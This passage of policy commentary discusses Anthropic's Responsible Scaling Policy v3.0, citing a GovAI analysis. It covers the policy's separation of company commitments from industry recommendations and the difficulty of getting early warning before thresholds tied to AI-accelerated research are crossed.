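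The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. The same applies to buffers, since an early warning has little value if the developer isn't prepared to act on it.

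The lack of an early warning matters most for automated research. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. By the time a company measures this doubling, its models may already be improving too fast for it to prepare new safeguards. Anthropic's policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger weaker versions of the same safeguards.
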